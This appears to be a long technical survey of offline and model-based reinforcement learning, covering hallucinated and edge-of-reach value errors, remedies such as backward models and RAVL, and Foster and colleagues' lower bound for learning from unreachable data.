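Their main test environment, Borderworld, is a grid in which the agent moves north, south, east or west and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the centre. A border of unreachable cells surrounds the grid. A neural network trained on such a grid learns that "west" moves the agent one cell to the left almost everywhere, and it will probably predict the same next to the border. The predicted transition is false and ends in an unreachable state.

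To isolate this error in the Borderworld test, the researchers gave the agent a model instead of training a network. The model was perfect except that it allowed moves into the border and within it. They stored the values in a table and set every entry to 1 at the start. With a discount of 0.9, a false move into the border then looks worth 0.9, while a goal 20 moves away is worth $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14.

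The experiment compared five ways of using the model. A forward model predicts what follows a state, and a backward model predicts what might have come before it. A one-step update bootstraps from the neighbouring state, while a multi-step update adds up the rewards along a simulated path and bootstraps from the path's last state.

| Use of the model | State whose value serves as the target | Result in Borderworld |
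| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward, one-step | The next simulated state | Stalled |
| Forward, multi-step | The last simulated state on the path | Stalled |
| Backward, one-step, repeated | The following state, which may be simulated | Stalled |
| Backward, one-step, not repeated | A real state | Learned |
| Backward, multi-step | The real state where the path ends | Learned |

The repeated one-step backward method fails because the model can step back from a real cell beside the border into a border cell, then step back again to the same real cell. The second update moves the real cell's value towards the border cell's value.

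Each method ran for 250,000 steps on a 42 × 42 grid, with results averaged over 30 runs. The three failing methods collected slightly more reward at first, then levelled off. After 100,000 steps, their tables contained high values for real cells beside the border, far from the only reward in the grid, and the agents moved towards the border. Ordinary Q-learning, which uses no model, did not fail this way, so the simulated updates must have caused the failure. In the two failing one-step methods, border values gradually fell because simulated moves update border cells too, but they fell too slowly to help.

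The values were stored in a table, so shared parameters played no part. Borderworld is an example of the false-arrival case above, and its starting value of 1 corresponds to the 10 at U.

### The backward remedy

Jafferjee and colleagues introduced the multi-step backward method as the remedy. In the A-B-U example, a backward model might wrongly predict that U leads to A. The method would then update U's entry towards the value of A. In a table this is harmless, because no real state's value depends on U's entry.

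If the value estimates share parameters, an update at U can still change the estimate at B, so the remedy blocks only one of the two routes. Jafferjee and colleagues expect an update at a simulated state far from the agent's real experience to disturb real values less than a misleading target at a real state does.

They then tested the methods, this time without building in a flaw, on three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), crossing a plane with puddles (Puddle World) and catching falling objects (Catcher). Each model was a neural network trained on 100,000 transitions and then held fixed, and the value function was a linear combination of 200 features taken from an already trained agent. The multi-step backward method did best on all three tasks. In Puddle World and Catcher, the three methods that had failed in Borderworld did worse than Q-learning, so their simulated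 updates hurt learning.

In Cartpole, however, two of those three methods beat Q-learning. The unrepeated backward method, which also never bootstraps from a simulated state, did worse than Q-learning in Puddle World, probably because it carries information back too slowly. Training the model on new data every 32 steps made the methods' results more similar in Cartpole, but the differences in Puddle World and Catcher remained.

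Borderworld is much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than these benchmarks. The benchmark comparisons show that some uses of a learned model are harmful, but hallucinated states are only one possible reason. A model can also predict a reachable but incorrect state, and bootstrapping from that would do harm too.

Low hallucinated values are even harder to correct online than high ones. If a false prediction makes an action look bad, the agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would fix the model.

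The remedy also has practical drawbacks. Many states can lead to the same state, so a backward model often has no single right answer. The cleaning robot at its dock, for example, may have come from the hall or the kitchen. Multi-step updates also need simulated actions that match the current policy. When the researchers discarded every path that didn't match, the one-step methods made about five times as many updates, and the unrepeated backward method overtook the multi-step one in Borderworld.

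### The edge-of-reach problem

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a perfect model could make offline learning much worse. If hallucinated values came from a wrong model, a better model should remove them.

The methods they examined learn a model from the log, then use it to generate short simulated runs, called rollouts, from the states in the log. An ordinary online algorithm trains on the result. Model errors build up with each step, so rollouts are typically 1 to 5 steps long, in tasks where an episode can last 1,000.

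When a state appears only at the end of rollouts, other states bootstrap from its value, but nothing trains that value because no transition starts there. In the A-B-U example, suppose rollouts are one step long and always start at A. The model correctly simulates "go" leading to B, and the rollout ends. If the network initially gives B a value of 10, "go" looks worth 9, and no later rollout will correct the error.

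Formally, a state $s$ is edge-of-reach for rollouts of length $k$ if some policy can arrive there at step $k$ but no policy can be there at any earlier step. With $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ for the probability of being in $s$ at step $t$ under policy $\pi$,

$$\exists\,\pi:\ \rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0, \qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \ \text{ for all } \pi \text{ and all } t<k.$$

This holds for deterministic dynamics. With random dynamics, almost any state may have a tiny probability, so the definition uses a small threshold instead of zero.

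The deployed agent may be able to reach an edge-of-reach state, and the transition into that state can be accurate. The defect is a missing record, which Sims and colleagues describe as the model-based version of the missing-action problem. As in the hallucinated value problem, a backup uses a value that no data support.

### Replacing the model with the truth

To separate this problem from model error, the researchers replaced the learned model in existing methods with the true dynamics and kept the short rollouts. Popular methods of this type lower the value of simulated steps where the model is uncertain. MOBILE, the strongest one in the comparison, measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several learned models. The true dynamics leave no uncertainty, so all the penalties become zero and the methods reduce to the same procedure, which can be tested once for all of them.

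The test used D4RL logs for three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The last two columns show results for RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues proposed.

| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
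| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
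| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics lowered MOBILE's average score from 96.7 to 38.5. The paper describes this as complete failure, which fits all three Walker2d logs and two of the Hopper logs, but not HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores barely changed.

The size of the value estimates also suggests that model error was not the cause. Without a penalty, the estimates on one Walker2d log grew past $10^{10}$. With a discount of 0.99, a constant reward $r$ adds up to at most $r/(1-0.99) = 100r$, so the model would have had to predict rewards of about $10^8$ per step to produce these estimates. Its predictions averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards, so the excess must have come from bootstrapping.

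Researchers identified the states responsible in a smaller experiment. The agent moved on a plane with known dynamics, in rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to steer the agent toward places without data, and after about 160 rounds the agent was reaching edge-of-reach states. Each overestimate drew more rollouts, which spread the overestimate further. The agent learned successfully when the researchers inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which affected 0.4% of the states in training.

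### How RAVL works, and what it cannot detect

Nobody can insert correct values in practice, because finding them is the purpose of training. RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, trains several Q-functions at once and bootstraps from the lowest:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} \hat{Q}_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

Where the data contain transitions from $s'$, the $N$ functions fit the same targets and give similar values, so taking the minimum changes little. At an edge-of-reach state, the functions have no common targets, so their values stay apart and the minimum is low. This makes the value estimates pessimistic without relying on model uncertainty. RAVL used ten Q-functions for most logs and thirty for Hopper medium-expert, together with a term that keeps them diverse. Its average score was 93.8 with learned models and 96.0 with the true dynamics, though the researchers retuned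 the strength of the diversity term for the true dynamics.

They concluded that older methods had been solving the edge-of-reach problem by accident, since models tend to be uncertain in the same distant regions where rollouts end. The evidence is suggestive. On three logs, an older method's model-uncertainty penalty correlated with the spread of RAVL's Q-functions at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. The two measures overlap, but much of the variation is unexplained.

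RAVL would not help in either of the first two A-B-U cases. With nine B records and one U record, every Q-function in the coarse class fits the value 1.9, so the minimum is also 1.9. If one in ten "go" records falsely ends in U and the log has records from U, every Q-function gives U a value of 10. Disagreement between Q-functions reveals states without training data, but it doesn't reveal spurious transitions because they are part of the training data.

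### Longer rollouts

Later work has confirmed that short rollouts can cause severe overestimation, and has found a different cure. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, extended the analysis to policies that use the whole history of an episode. For a rollout of $H$ steps, they bound the error in the first value by

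$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j + \gamma^H\varepsilon,$$

where the $\delta_j$ are the fitting errors along the way and $\varepsilon$ is the error at the untrained final state. With a discount of 0.99, 95% of $\varepsilon$ survives a rollout of 5 steps. After 64 steps the share is 53%, and after 512 steps it is under 1%. Lengthening the rollout therefore shrinks the contribution of the untrained value without any need to detect it.

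Their algorithm, NEUBAY, uses a hundred learned models and ends a rollout when their disagreement exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set from the disagreement on logged data. A stricter threshold keeps the rollout closer to what the models know. If model error were the main problem, stricter should be better. The average score over twelve D4RL locomotion logs fell instead:

| Threshold, as a quantile of disagreement on the log | Average score |
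| --- | --- |
| 1.0 (most permissive) | 80.1 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 |
| 0.9 (strictest) | 22.5 |

In the failed runs, the estimated values were far above the policies' actual returns. The successful runs typically used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, many times longer than had been customary. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) similarly warns that very short rollouts cause bootstrapping biases to accumulate over a long task.

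Penalties can still help when rollouts are long. Ni and colleagues found that adding a penalty for model uncertainty raised the score on Hopper medium from 54.2 to 105.8, although a small penalty made little difference to the overall average and a large one reduced it. NEUBAY averaged only 28.8 on the AntMaze logs, where the best model-based method scored 64.9. Long rollouts need a model that stays accurate over hundreds of steps, and these mazes are hard to model. A concurrent method, ADM-v2, runs its model for full episodes and does use a penalty. Ni and colleagues report that very long rollouts helped ADM-v2 most when the penalty was strong and could hurt when it was weak.

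Ni and colleagues add a detail that connects the two routes in the A-B-U example. In a neural network, an edge-of-reach state doesn't keep its initial value, because training on other states changes the parameters they share. Backups then carry the changed value to the states before it, so a single overestimate can spread by both routes in turn.

### When the simulated records are wrong

Other research has qualified the idea that simulated data do harm mainly by inflating values. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found that adding simulated transitions helped in OpenAI Gym control tasks but significantly reduced performance in most DeepMind Control Suite tasks, although the two collections use the same physics engine and contain similar tasks.

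Barkley and Fridovich-Keil later found an explanation that involves values that are too low. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), they examined MBPO, a widely used online Dyna-style method, on a task in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up. They used one-step rollouts, so errors could not build up. MBPO trains one network to predict both the next state and the reward. Because the two were on different scales, training gave the reward too little weight, and the network predicted rewards near zero even where the real ones were clearly positive. Most of the training data were simulated, so the false rewards outweighed the real ones.

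The same thing would happen in the A-B-U example if nine out of ten B records were simulated and gave a reward of 0. The value of B would fall to 0.1 and that of "go" to 0.09, even though no state is hallucinated. Using a backward model or taking the lowest of several Q-functions would not fix this, because the error is in the recorded reward.

MBPO's second fault was that it predicted the change in state instead of the next state, which made its predictions on this task much less certain. Putting states and rewards on a common scale and predicting the next state directly let the method learn, though neither change was enough alone. With both changes, it outperformed its model-free counterpart in five of seven tasks where it had previously failed.

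Model error can also inflate values when the log lacks bad outcomes. Sims and colleagues note that models for the main benchmarks are very accurate, but that other environments may combine model error with edge-of-reach effects. Singh found a case of inflation from model error in the ANYmal D log, which records no falls. Policies trained in simulators rebuilt from that log fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in those simulators, but in all 80 test episodes in a physics engine. In the learned simulators, the policies had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original researchers' policy. There the simulators produced false transitions in which the robot stayed upright, and the log contained no falls that could have corrected this error.

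## Why can a learner not tell unreachable data from the rest?

A finer function class would have fixed the A-B-U example, but Foster and colleagues proved that even the right class and algorithm can't always cope with unreachable data. In their example, every record is true, coverage is good by the usual measure, and the function class contains the correct value function of every policy. Even so, no algorithm can reliably find a good policy unless the number of records grows with the number of states.

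### The conjecture behind the theorem

The theorem settled a question raised by Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. At the time, guarantees for learning value functions under ordinary concentrability required Bellman completeness or some other condition stronger than realizability. With completeness, Chen and Jiang showed that the repeated regression known as fitted Q-iteration needs a number of records proportional to

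$$\frac{C\,\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

They conjectured that concentrability and realizability alone would not give any guarantee of this kind, whatever the algorithm.

They could not prove it, but they showed why two natural approaches to a proof would fail. The first, often used for lower bounds in statistics, starts from an exponentially large family of possible problems. It fails because a learner that knows the list $\mathcal{M}$ of possible environments needs only about $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$ records, up to the other factors in the formula. The second uses a small environment and hides the identity of each state, so that the learner sees only the values the candidate functions give it. It fails because, if the data adequately covers every state-action pair, the learner can merge all states with identical values and still learn $Q^{\star}$ from a number of records polynomial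 in the number of states.

A year later, Xie and Jiang (2020) made the conjecture look less certain. Their paper, *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, presented an algorithm that needs only realizability, although it requires stricter coverage than concentrability. The algorithm compares candidate functions in pairs. They concluded that if hard cases existed, one could be built with two candidate functions or with a class of piecewise constant functions.

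Xie and Jiang also showed that their own algorithm fails under ordinary concentrability on a log deliberately constructed to omit data from certain states. Foster and colleagues credit them as the first to notice over-coverage. But the failure of one algorithm doesn't rule out a better one. Other researchers had proved impossibility results for all algorithms, but under weaker coverage conditions, so missing data could still explain those results.

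### What the theorem states

Theorem 1.1 holds for any discount factor $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1 and any number $S \ge 9$. It asserts that there is a family of environments with two actions and at most $S$ states, a class $\mathcal{F}$ of two functions, and a data distribution $\mu$, with these properties:

- In every environment of the family, $\mathcal{F}$ contains $Q^{\pi}$ for every policy $\pi$, and the concentrability coefficient is at most 16.
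- For any algorithm that uses fewer than $c\,S^{1/3}$ records, there is an environment in the family where

$$J(\pi^{\star}) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat{\pi})] \ \ge\ \frac{c'}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected return, $\pi^{\star}$ is the best policy, $\hat{\pi}$ is the learned policy, and $c$ and $c'$ are fixed positive constants. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the loss is a fixed fraction of that maximum.

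The theorem covers algorithms with unlimited computing time, including those given the whole family and the data distribution in advance. Their input doesn't specify which member of the family produced the log.

Under the original theorem, every algorithm fails in some environment, but that environment can differ between algorithms. Che restates the theorem as if there were a single environment in which every algorithm fails. No such environment exists, because an algorithm that always outputs that environment's best action would succeed there without any data.

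### A hidden set of reachable states

Each environment has one start state, $N$ intermediate states and four end states called W, X, Y and Z, so $S = N + 5$. Only the agent's decision in the start state matters. Action 1 takes it to W, and action 2 takes it to an intermediate state chosen at random from a hidden subset $I$. Foster and colleagues call the states in $I$ planted and the other intermediate states unplanted.

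A planted state leads to X with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to Y. An unplanted state leads to Z with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to Y. Once the agent reaches an end state, it stays there forever and collects a fixed reward at every step: $3\gamma/8$ in W, 1 in X, 0 in Y and $\alpha/\beta$ in Z. Outside the start state, both actions have the same effect.

No policy can reach an unplanted state, because action 2 leads only to planted ones. Z is unreachable too, since only unplanted states lead to it.

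The environments fall into two families. Within a family, they differ only in which states are planted. The values below assume $\gamma = 0.9$.

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of X from a planted state ($\alpha$) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from an unplanted state ($\beta$) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
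| Value of action 1 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Value of action 2 | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Best first action | 1 | 2 |

To choose well, the learner has to find out whether $\alpha$ is 1/4 or 1/2. This would be easy if all the intermediate records came from planted states. X would follow a quarter of the time in family 1 and half the time in family 2. A learner that looked at 50 such records and chose action 2 if X appeared at least 19 times would be right about 97% of the time.

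The actual log draws evenly from all the intermediate states, planted and unplanted. Out of 1,000 such records, the expected numbers are:

| Source of the records | Family 1: X | Family 1: Y | Family 1: Z | Family 2: X | Family 2: Y | Family 2: Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted states | 125 | 375 | 0 | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| Unplanted states | 0 | 125 | 375 | 0 | 375 | 375 |
| All | 125 | 500 | 375 | 125 | 500 | 375 |

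The learner sees only the bottom row, which is 1/8 X, 1/2 Y and 3/8 Z for both families. Family 1 has twice as many planted states, but each leads to X half as often. The learner can estimate the product of $\alpha$ and the planted share from the frequency of X, but it cannot separate the two without knowing which states are planted.

The frequencies match whenever the planted share $\theta$ times $\alpha$ is the same in both families and the unplanted share times $\beta$ is also the same in both. Other numbers that meet this condition give a similar theorem, provided that the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and the reward in W makes a different first action best in each family.

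Some records do identify planted states. One record in 16 shows action 2 taken in the start state, and the next state in that record must be planted. This is the first step of the forward search described earlier for finding unreachable transitions. The search gets no further because, when $N$ is very large, the log hardly ever contains another record of the same state.

An unplanted state also has no feature that identifies it as unplanted. The same state is planted in half of the environments in family 1 and a quarter of those in family 2, so whether it is reachable depends on the environment that produced the log.

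Jia and colleagues consider a learner whose function class gives two states the same values. The learner can't use the function class to tell whether the states behave alike, and the rest of the log doesn't help because each state probably appears at most once. Intuitively, the learner can do no better than to treat the two states as one.

### Why two candidate functions are enough

Every policy has the same Q-function because the actions matter only in the start state, and the agent never returns there. All the environments in a family also share this Q-function. A planted state leads to a reward of 1 with probability $\alpha$, so its expected reward per step afterwards is $\alpha$. An unplanted state leads to a reward of $\alpha/\beta$ with probability $\beta$, which also gives $\alpha$. Foster and colleagues set the reward in Z to make the two expected rewards equal.

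The class therefore needs only two functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, one for each family, however many hidden sets there are. With 1,000 intermediate states, there are about $10^{299}$ ways to plant half of them. The logarithm of that number, about 690, grows roughly in proportion to $N$, so a learner that works from the list of possible environments has a guarantee only once it has on the order of $N$ records. This is how the construction avoids Chen and Jiang's first obstacle.

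With only two candidates, the learner might try to test each one against the log. The obvious test is a Bellman backup: does the candidate's value for an intermediate state match the average value it gives to the states that follow? Leaving out the common factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, both functions give X a value of 1 and Y a value of 0. They differ on Z, where $f_1$ gives 1/3 and $f_2$ gives 1. The averages are

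$$f_1:\ \tfrac18\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac14, \qquad f_2:\ \tfrac18\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac38\cdot 1=\tfrac12.$$

These are the values that $f_1$ and $f_2$ give to the intermediate states, so each function matches its own targets, whichever family produced the log. Even with unlimited data, fitted Q-iteration with this class would stay at whichever function it started from. Bootstrapping makes this possible because the target used to check each function includes that function's own estimate for Z.

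Comparing squared errors doesn't help either. For a candidate $f$, write $V_f(s')$ for its highest value in the next state. Chen and Jiang show that the expected squared difference between $f$ and its sampled target has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,a)-r-\gamma V_f(s'))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}f)^2\big]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(V_f(s')\mid s,a)\big].$$

The first part is the true Bellman error, which is zero for the correct function. The second comes from the randomness of the next state and penalizes functions whose values vary a lot across the possible next states.

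In the same units as before, the total for an intermediate state is 5/48 for $f_1$ and 12/48 for $f_2$ in both families. A learner that picked the smaller total would always choose $f_1$, which is wrong in family 2. In that family, the 5/48 for $f_1$ consists of 1/48 real error and 4/48 randomness, while the 12/48 for $f_2$ is all randomness. The learner can get the totals from the log, but not this breakdown.

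### Good coverage, with one reward missing

One-eighth of the log comes from the start state, half from the intermediate states, and one-eighth from each of W, X and Y. Each action appears equally often. There are three cases to check for the concentrability ratio:

- At the first step, a policy can take either action in the start state with probability 1. Each of these pairs makes up 1/16 of the log, so the ratio is 16.
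- At the second step, a policy that chose action 2 is in one of at least $N/4$ planted states. It is at any particular pair with probability at most $4/N$. Each pair makes up $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1N\cdot\tfrac12 = 1/(4N)$ of the log, so the ratio is again at most 16.
- From then on, the agent is in W, X or Y. Each pair there makes up 1/16 of the log, so the ratio is at most 16.

The coefficient doesn't grow with $N$. The unplanted states, which supply a quarter of the log in family 1 and three-eighths in family 2, don't affect it either.

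The log contains many transitions into Z but none that start there. Each transition records the reward for the state it starts from, so the log has no reward from Z. One record from Z would identify the family, because the reward there is 1/3 in family 1 and 1 in family 2. Concentrability doesn't require such a record, because no policy reaches Z. All other rewards are the same in both families, so the logged rewards carry no information about which family generated the data.

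Z plays much the same role as the edge-of-reach states in short rollouts, except that the transitions into Z are unreachable as well.

Adding more unreachable data would therefore solve the problem as well as removing it. If the log included the reward in Z, the learner could merge all the intermediate states and calculate their common value from the observed frequencies, without identifying the planted ones. This log doesn't meet Xie and Jiang's stricter coverage condition, which would require records from Z.

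### What a second record of the same state would show

Although single records have the same frequencies in both families, pairs of records from the same state do not. If the log contains two records of a randomly chosen intermediate state, the probabilities of the possible outcomes are:

| The two next states | Family 1 | Family 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X both times | 1/32 | 2/32 |
| Y both times | 10/32 | 8/32 |
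| Z both times | 9/32 | 6/32 |
| X once, Y once | 6/32 | 4/32 |
| Z once, Y once | 6/32 | 12/32 |
| X once, Z once | 0 | 0 |

For example, the combination of one Z and one Y is twice as common in family 2. A modest number of repeated states would be enough to tell the families apart.

A repeat is even more useful if the first record shows action 2 leading from the start state to the repeated state. The learner then knows the state is planted, and the second record shows what follows it. With fifty such matches, the learner could run the easy test described earlier.

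Two independent samples from the same state would also let a learner separate the Bellman error from the randomness. A researcher with a simulator can get them by returning to the state and repeating the action. Chen and Jiang note that realizability is then the only condition needed on the function class. Someone with only a log from patients or drivers cannot go back to collect the second sample.

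### How the proof works

The proof treats learning as guessing which family a log came from. Suppose someone picks an environment at random from family 1 and generates a log of $n$ records. Let $\mathbb{P}_1$ be the probability distribution over logs, averaged over all possible hidden sets, and let $\mathbb{P}_2$ be the corresponding distribution for family 2. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the family can always be determined from the log.

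Any rule for choosing the first action has some probability of error in each family, and the two must add up to at least $1 - D_{\mathrm{TV}}$. Choosing the wrong action costs at least $\gamma^2/(8(1-\gamma))$. In at least one environment, the expected loss is therefore at least

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{16(1-\gamma)}\big(1-D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathbb{P}_1,\mathbb{P}_2)\big).$$

Foster and colleagues then prove that the distance is at most 1/2 if

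$$n \le \frac{(S-5)^{1/3}}{20}.$$

Under that condition, a learner will choose the wrong first action at least a quarter of the time in some environment. Choosing by coin flip would be wrong half the time.

To bound the distance, they compare each family with a reference environment in which all the intermediate states behave alike. Each leads to X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8, and action 2 can lead to any of them. It is the environment a learner would get by merging the intermediate states. The comparison uses another measure of difference, the chi-squared divergence, which can be written as an average over two hidden sets $I$ and $I'$ drawn independently from the same family:

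$$D_{\chi^2}=\mathbb{E}_{I,I'}\left[\left(1+\kappa\left(\frac{|I\cap I'|}{\theta^2N}-1\right)\right)^{n}\right]-1.$$

For the numbers above, $\kappa$ is 3/8 in family 1 and 7/48 in family 2. Two random sets that each contain a fraction $\theta$ of the $N$ states have about $\theta^2N$ in common. If the overlap were always exactly $\theta^2N$, the inner bracket would be zero, and so would the divergence. With many states, the overlap is nearly always very close to this value. For two random halves of a trillion states, it typically differs by about one part in a million.

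The cube root comes from how the proof handles pairs of hidden sets with unusually large overlaps. It treats them separately from pairs with ordinary overlaps, which must lie within roughly $1/n$ of the expected value to keep the $n$th power close to 1. The probability of a larger overlap is then at most about $e^{-aN/n^2}$ for some constant $a$, but the proof's bound on such a pair's contribution is as large as $e^{bn}$, for another constant $b$. The first factor outweighs the second when $N$ exceeds some multiple of $n^3$.

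### Evaluating a policy, and learning online

In this construction, policy evaluation, which only requires estimating the return of a given policy, is just as hard as policy learning. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing action 2 is worth either 2.03 or 4.05, and the value of action 1 is known to be 3.04. A learner that could reliably estimate the value of always choosing action 2 to within 1 could choose the better action, so the estimate needs at least as many records as the choice.

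Foster and colleagues extend the result in two ways, first to smaller losses. Suppose that, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the episode starts in a dead state where nothing happens, and that the log contains the dead state in the same proportion. Concentrability stays at 16 or below, but only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records is informative, so getting within a small multiple of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the best return takes on the order of $S^{1/3}/\varepsilon$ records. The second extension removes the endless stay in the end states and shows that the problem is hard even when episodes last only three steps.

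The same problem is easy for an online learner, which can choose action 2 about 50 times and count how often it ends in X. It never visits an unplanted state and doesn't need to know which states are planted. It needs the same number of trials for a thousand states as for a trillion, but an offline learner needs more records as the number of states grows. Adding states can therefore make the gap between online and offline learning arbitrarily large.

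This remains true even if the value function is a weighted sum of two known features, since $f_1$ and $f_2$ can serve as those features. In an earlier result of this type by Zanette, the gap grew exponentially with the number of features.

The learner doesn't have to begin in the normal start state. Foster and colleagues point out that all-policy realizability and concentrability are enough if it can start new runs from the states in the log. In this example, a run from an unplanted state may end in Z, where the learner would see the missing reward. The learner could average the returns even without knowing where each run began, because planted and unplanted states have the same value.

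### How far the result reaches

The theorem concerns very large state spaces, and even there it rules out only modest dataset sizes. With a trillion states, the condition on $n$ gives $10{,}000/20 = 500$, so the lemma rules out success with 500 records but does not apply to 501. Ruling out success with a million records requires about $8 \times 10^{21}$ states.

The same average can be bounded much more tightly by combining the inequality $(1+x)^n \le e^{nx}$ with Hoeffding's bound on how much the overlap varies, which avoids separating ordinary from exceptional overlaps. The total variation distance is then at most 0.41 when $n = \sqrt{N}$, so a million records are still too few with a trillion intermediate states.

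The problem becomes solvable roughly when the log contains fifty matches between a planted state reached from the start and a later record of that state. In this construction, a log of $n$ records contains about $n^2/(32N)$ such matches, where $N$ is the number of states. Fifty matches therefore require $n = 40\sqrt{N}$ records, or 40 million for a trillion states. With a trillion states and only 500 records, the chance that any intermediate state appears twice is about three in 100 million.

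State spaces of this size are common. A robot with twelve sensors, each with 100 possible readings, has up to $10^{24}$ states, and even the original lemma shows that five million records are too few for a space that large. But a real robot's readings are concentrated in a small part of that space, while the log in the theorem is spread evenly over all the intermediate states.

The result requires random transitions. If each state and action always led to the same next state, a second record of the same state and action would add nothing to the first, and the variance term in the squared error would vanish. Foster and colleagues note that choosing the candidate with the smallest squared error then works under concentrability and realizability. Earlier impossibility proofs used deterministic environments, which is one reason they could not settle the conjecture.

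A more practical limitation is that the theorem's intermediate states have no useful features. Any subset of them may be planted, so a learner that finds one state reachable learns almost nothing about the others. A cleaning robot's camera images can be more informative. The shelf records may all show the floor from a metre up, and a learner could recognize them by comparing them with records of ordinary runs from the dock, which show reachable views. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it supports Che's claim about the shelf records only for the worst case, in which nothing about a state indicates whether the agent can get there.

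The log is also contrived. It contains data from every unplanted state but none from Z, even though those states often lead to Z. Someone who placed a robot in unplanted states and let it run would soon have recorded the reward in Z. Jia and colleagues made this objection, calling the way the data arise somewhat unnatural. Foster and colleagues had partly anticipated it with their second theorem, which uses data from states that policies can reach.

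## When are complete trajectories enough?

Foster and colleagues' example, in which the set of reachable states is hidden, is easy with complete episodes. If a policy picks every action by coin flip for 100 episodes, about 50 of them take action 2 and pass through a planted state. Those are enough for the learner to identify the family by counting X endings, regardless of the number of states. This log's concentrability coefficient is 4.

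In 2024 Tkachuk and colleagues proved that complete episodes also suffice for a much larger class of problems.

### What the theorem requires

The task lasts $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting. The log consists of complete episodes from a single policy and has full coverage, with concentrability $C$. The remaining assumption is that the value function of every policy is a weighted sum of $d$ known features:

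$$q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h^{\pi}.$$

The learner knows the features $\phi$ but not the weights $\theta$, which can differ between policies and between steps. For a cleaning robot, the features might include its battery charge and its distance from the dock. The assumption is strong because it must hold even for absurd policies, such as driving in circles until the battery is flat.

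Under these conditions, the learner finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with high probability from about

$$n \approx \frac{C^4H^7d^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of states does not appear.

### Why one-step targets fail

Linear value functions do not guarantee Bellman completeness. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) gives an example. In one state, going up gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, while going down gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state that gives another 0.5. Both actions have value 1 under every policy, so a single feature that equals 1 for both represents their values exactly.

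Suppose the learner estimates the value of the state that follows "down" as 0.3 instead of 0.5. The one-step target is then 1 for "up" and 0.8 for "down". The feature is the same for both actions, so no weight can fit both targets. If the log contains the two actions equally often, regression predicts 0.9 for both. More data would not remove this error, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states. Che explains that, with $d$ features and $H$ steps, such errors can grow from the order of $\sqrt{d}$ at the last step to $d^{H/2}$ at the first. With ten features and ten steps, they would grow from about 3 to 100,000.

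### Skipping states where the choice hardly matters

The range of a state is the largest difference that the choice of action can make there, under any later behaviour:

$$\mathrm{range}(s)=\sup_{\pi}\max_{a,a'}\big[q^{\pi}(s,a)-q^{\pi}(s,a')\big].$$

Both states in the example have a range of zero. Low-range states cause trouble because two actions can have nearly equal values, and therefore nearly equal features, while their rewards and next states differ.

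The remedy comes from work on online learning by Weisz, György and Szepesvári. When an episode enters a low-range state, the learner doesn't use the value estimate there. It keeps adding up the logged rewards until the episode reaches a state where the choice of action matters, and bootstraps from that state. In the example, the learner continues past the state after "down" and gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as for "up".

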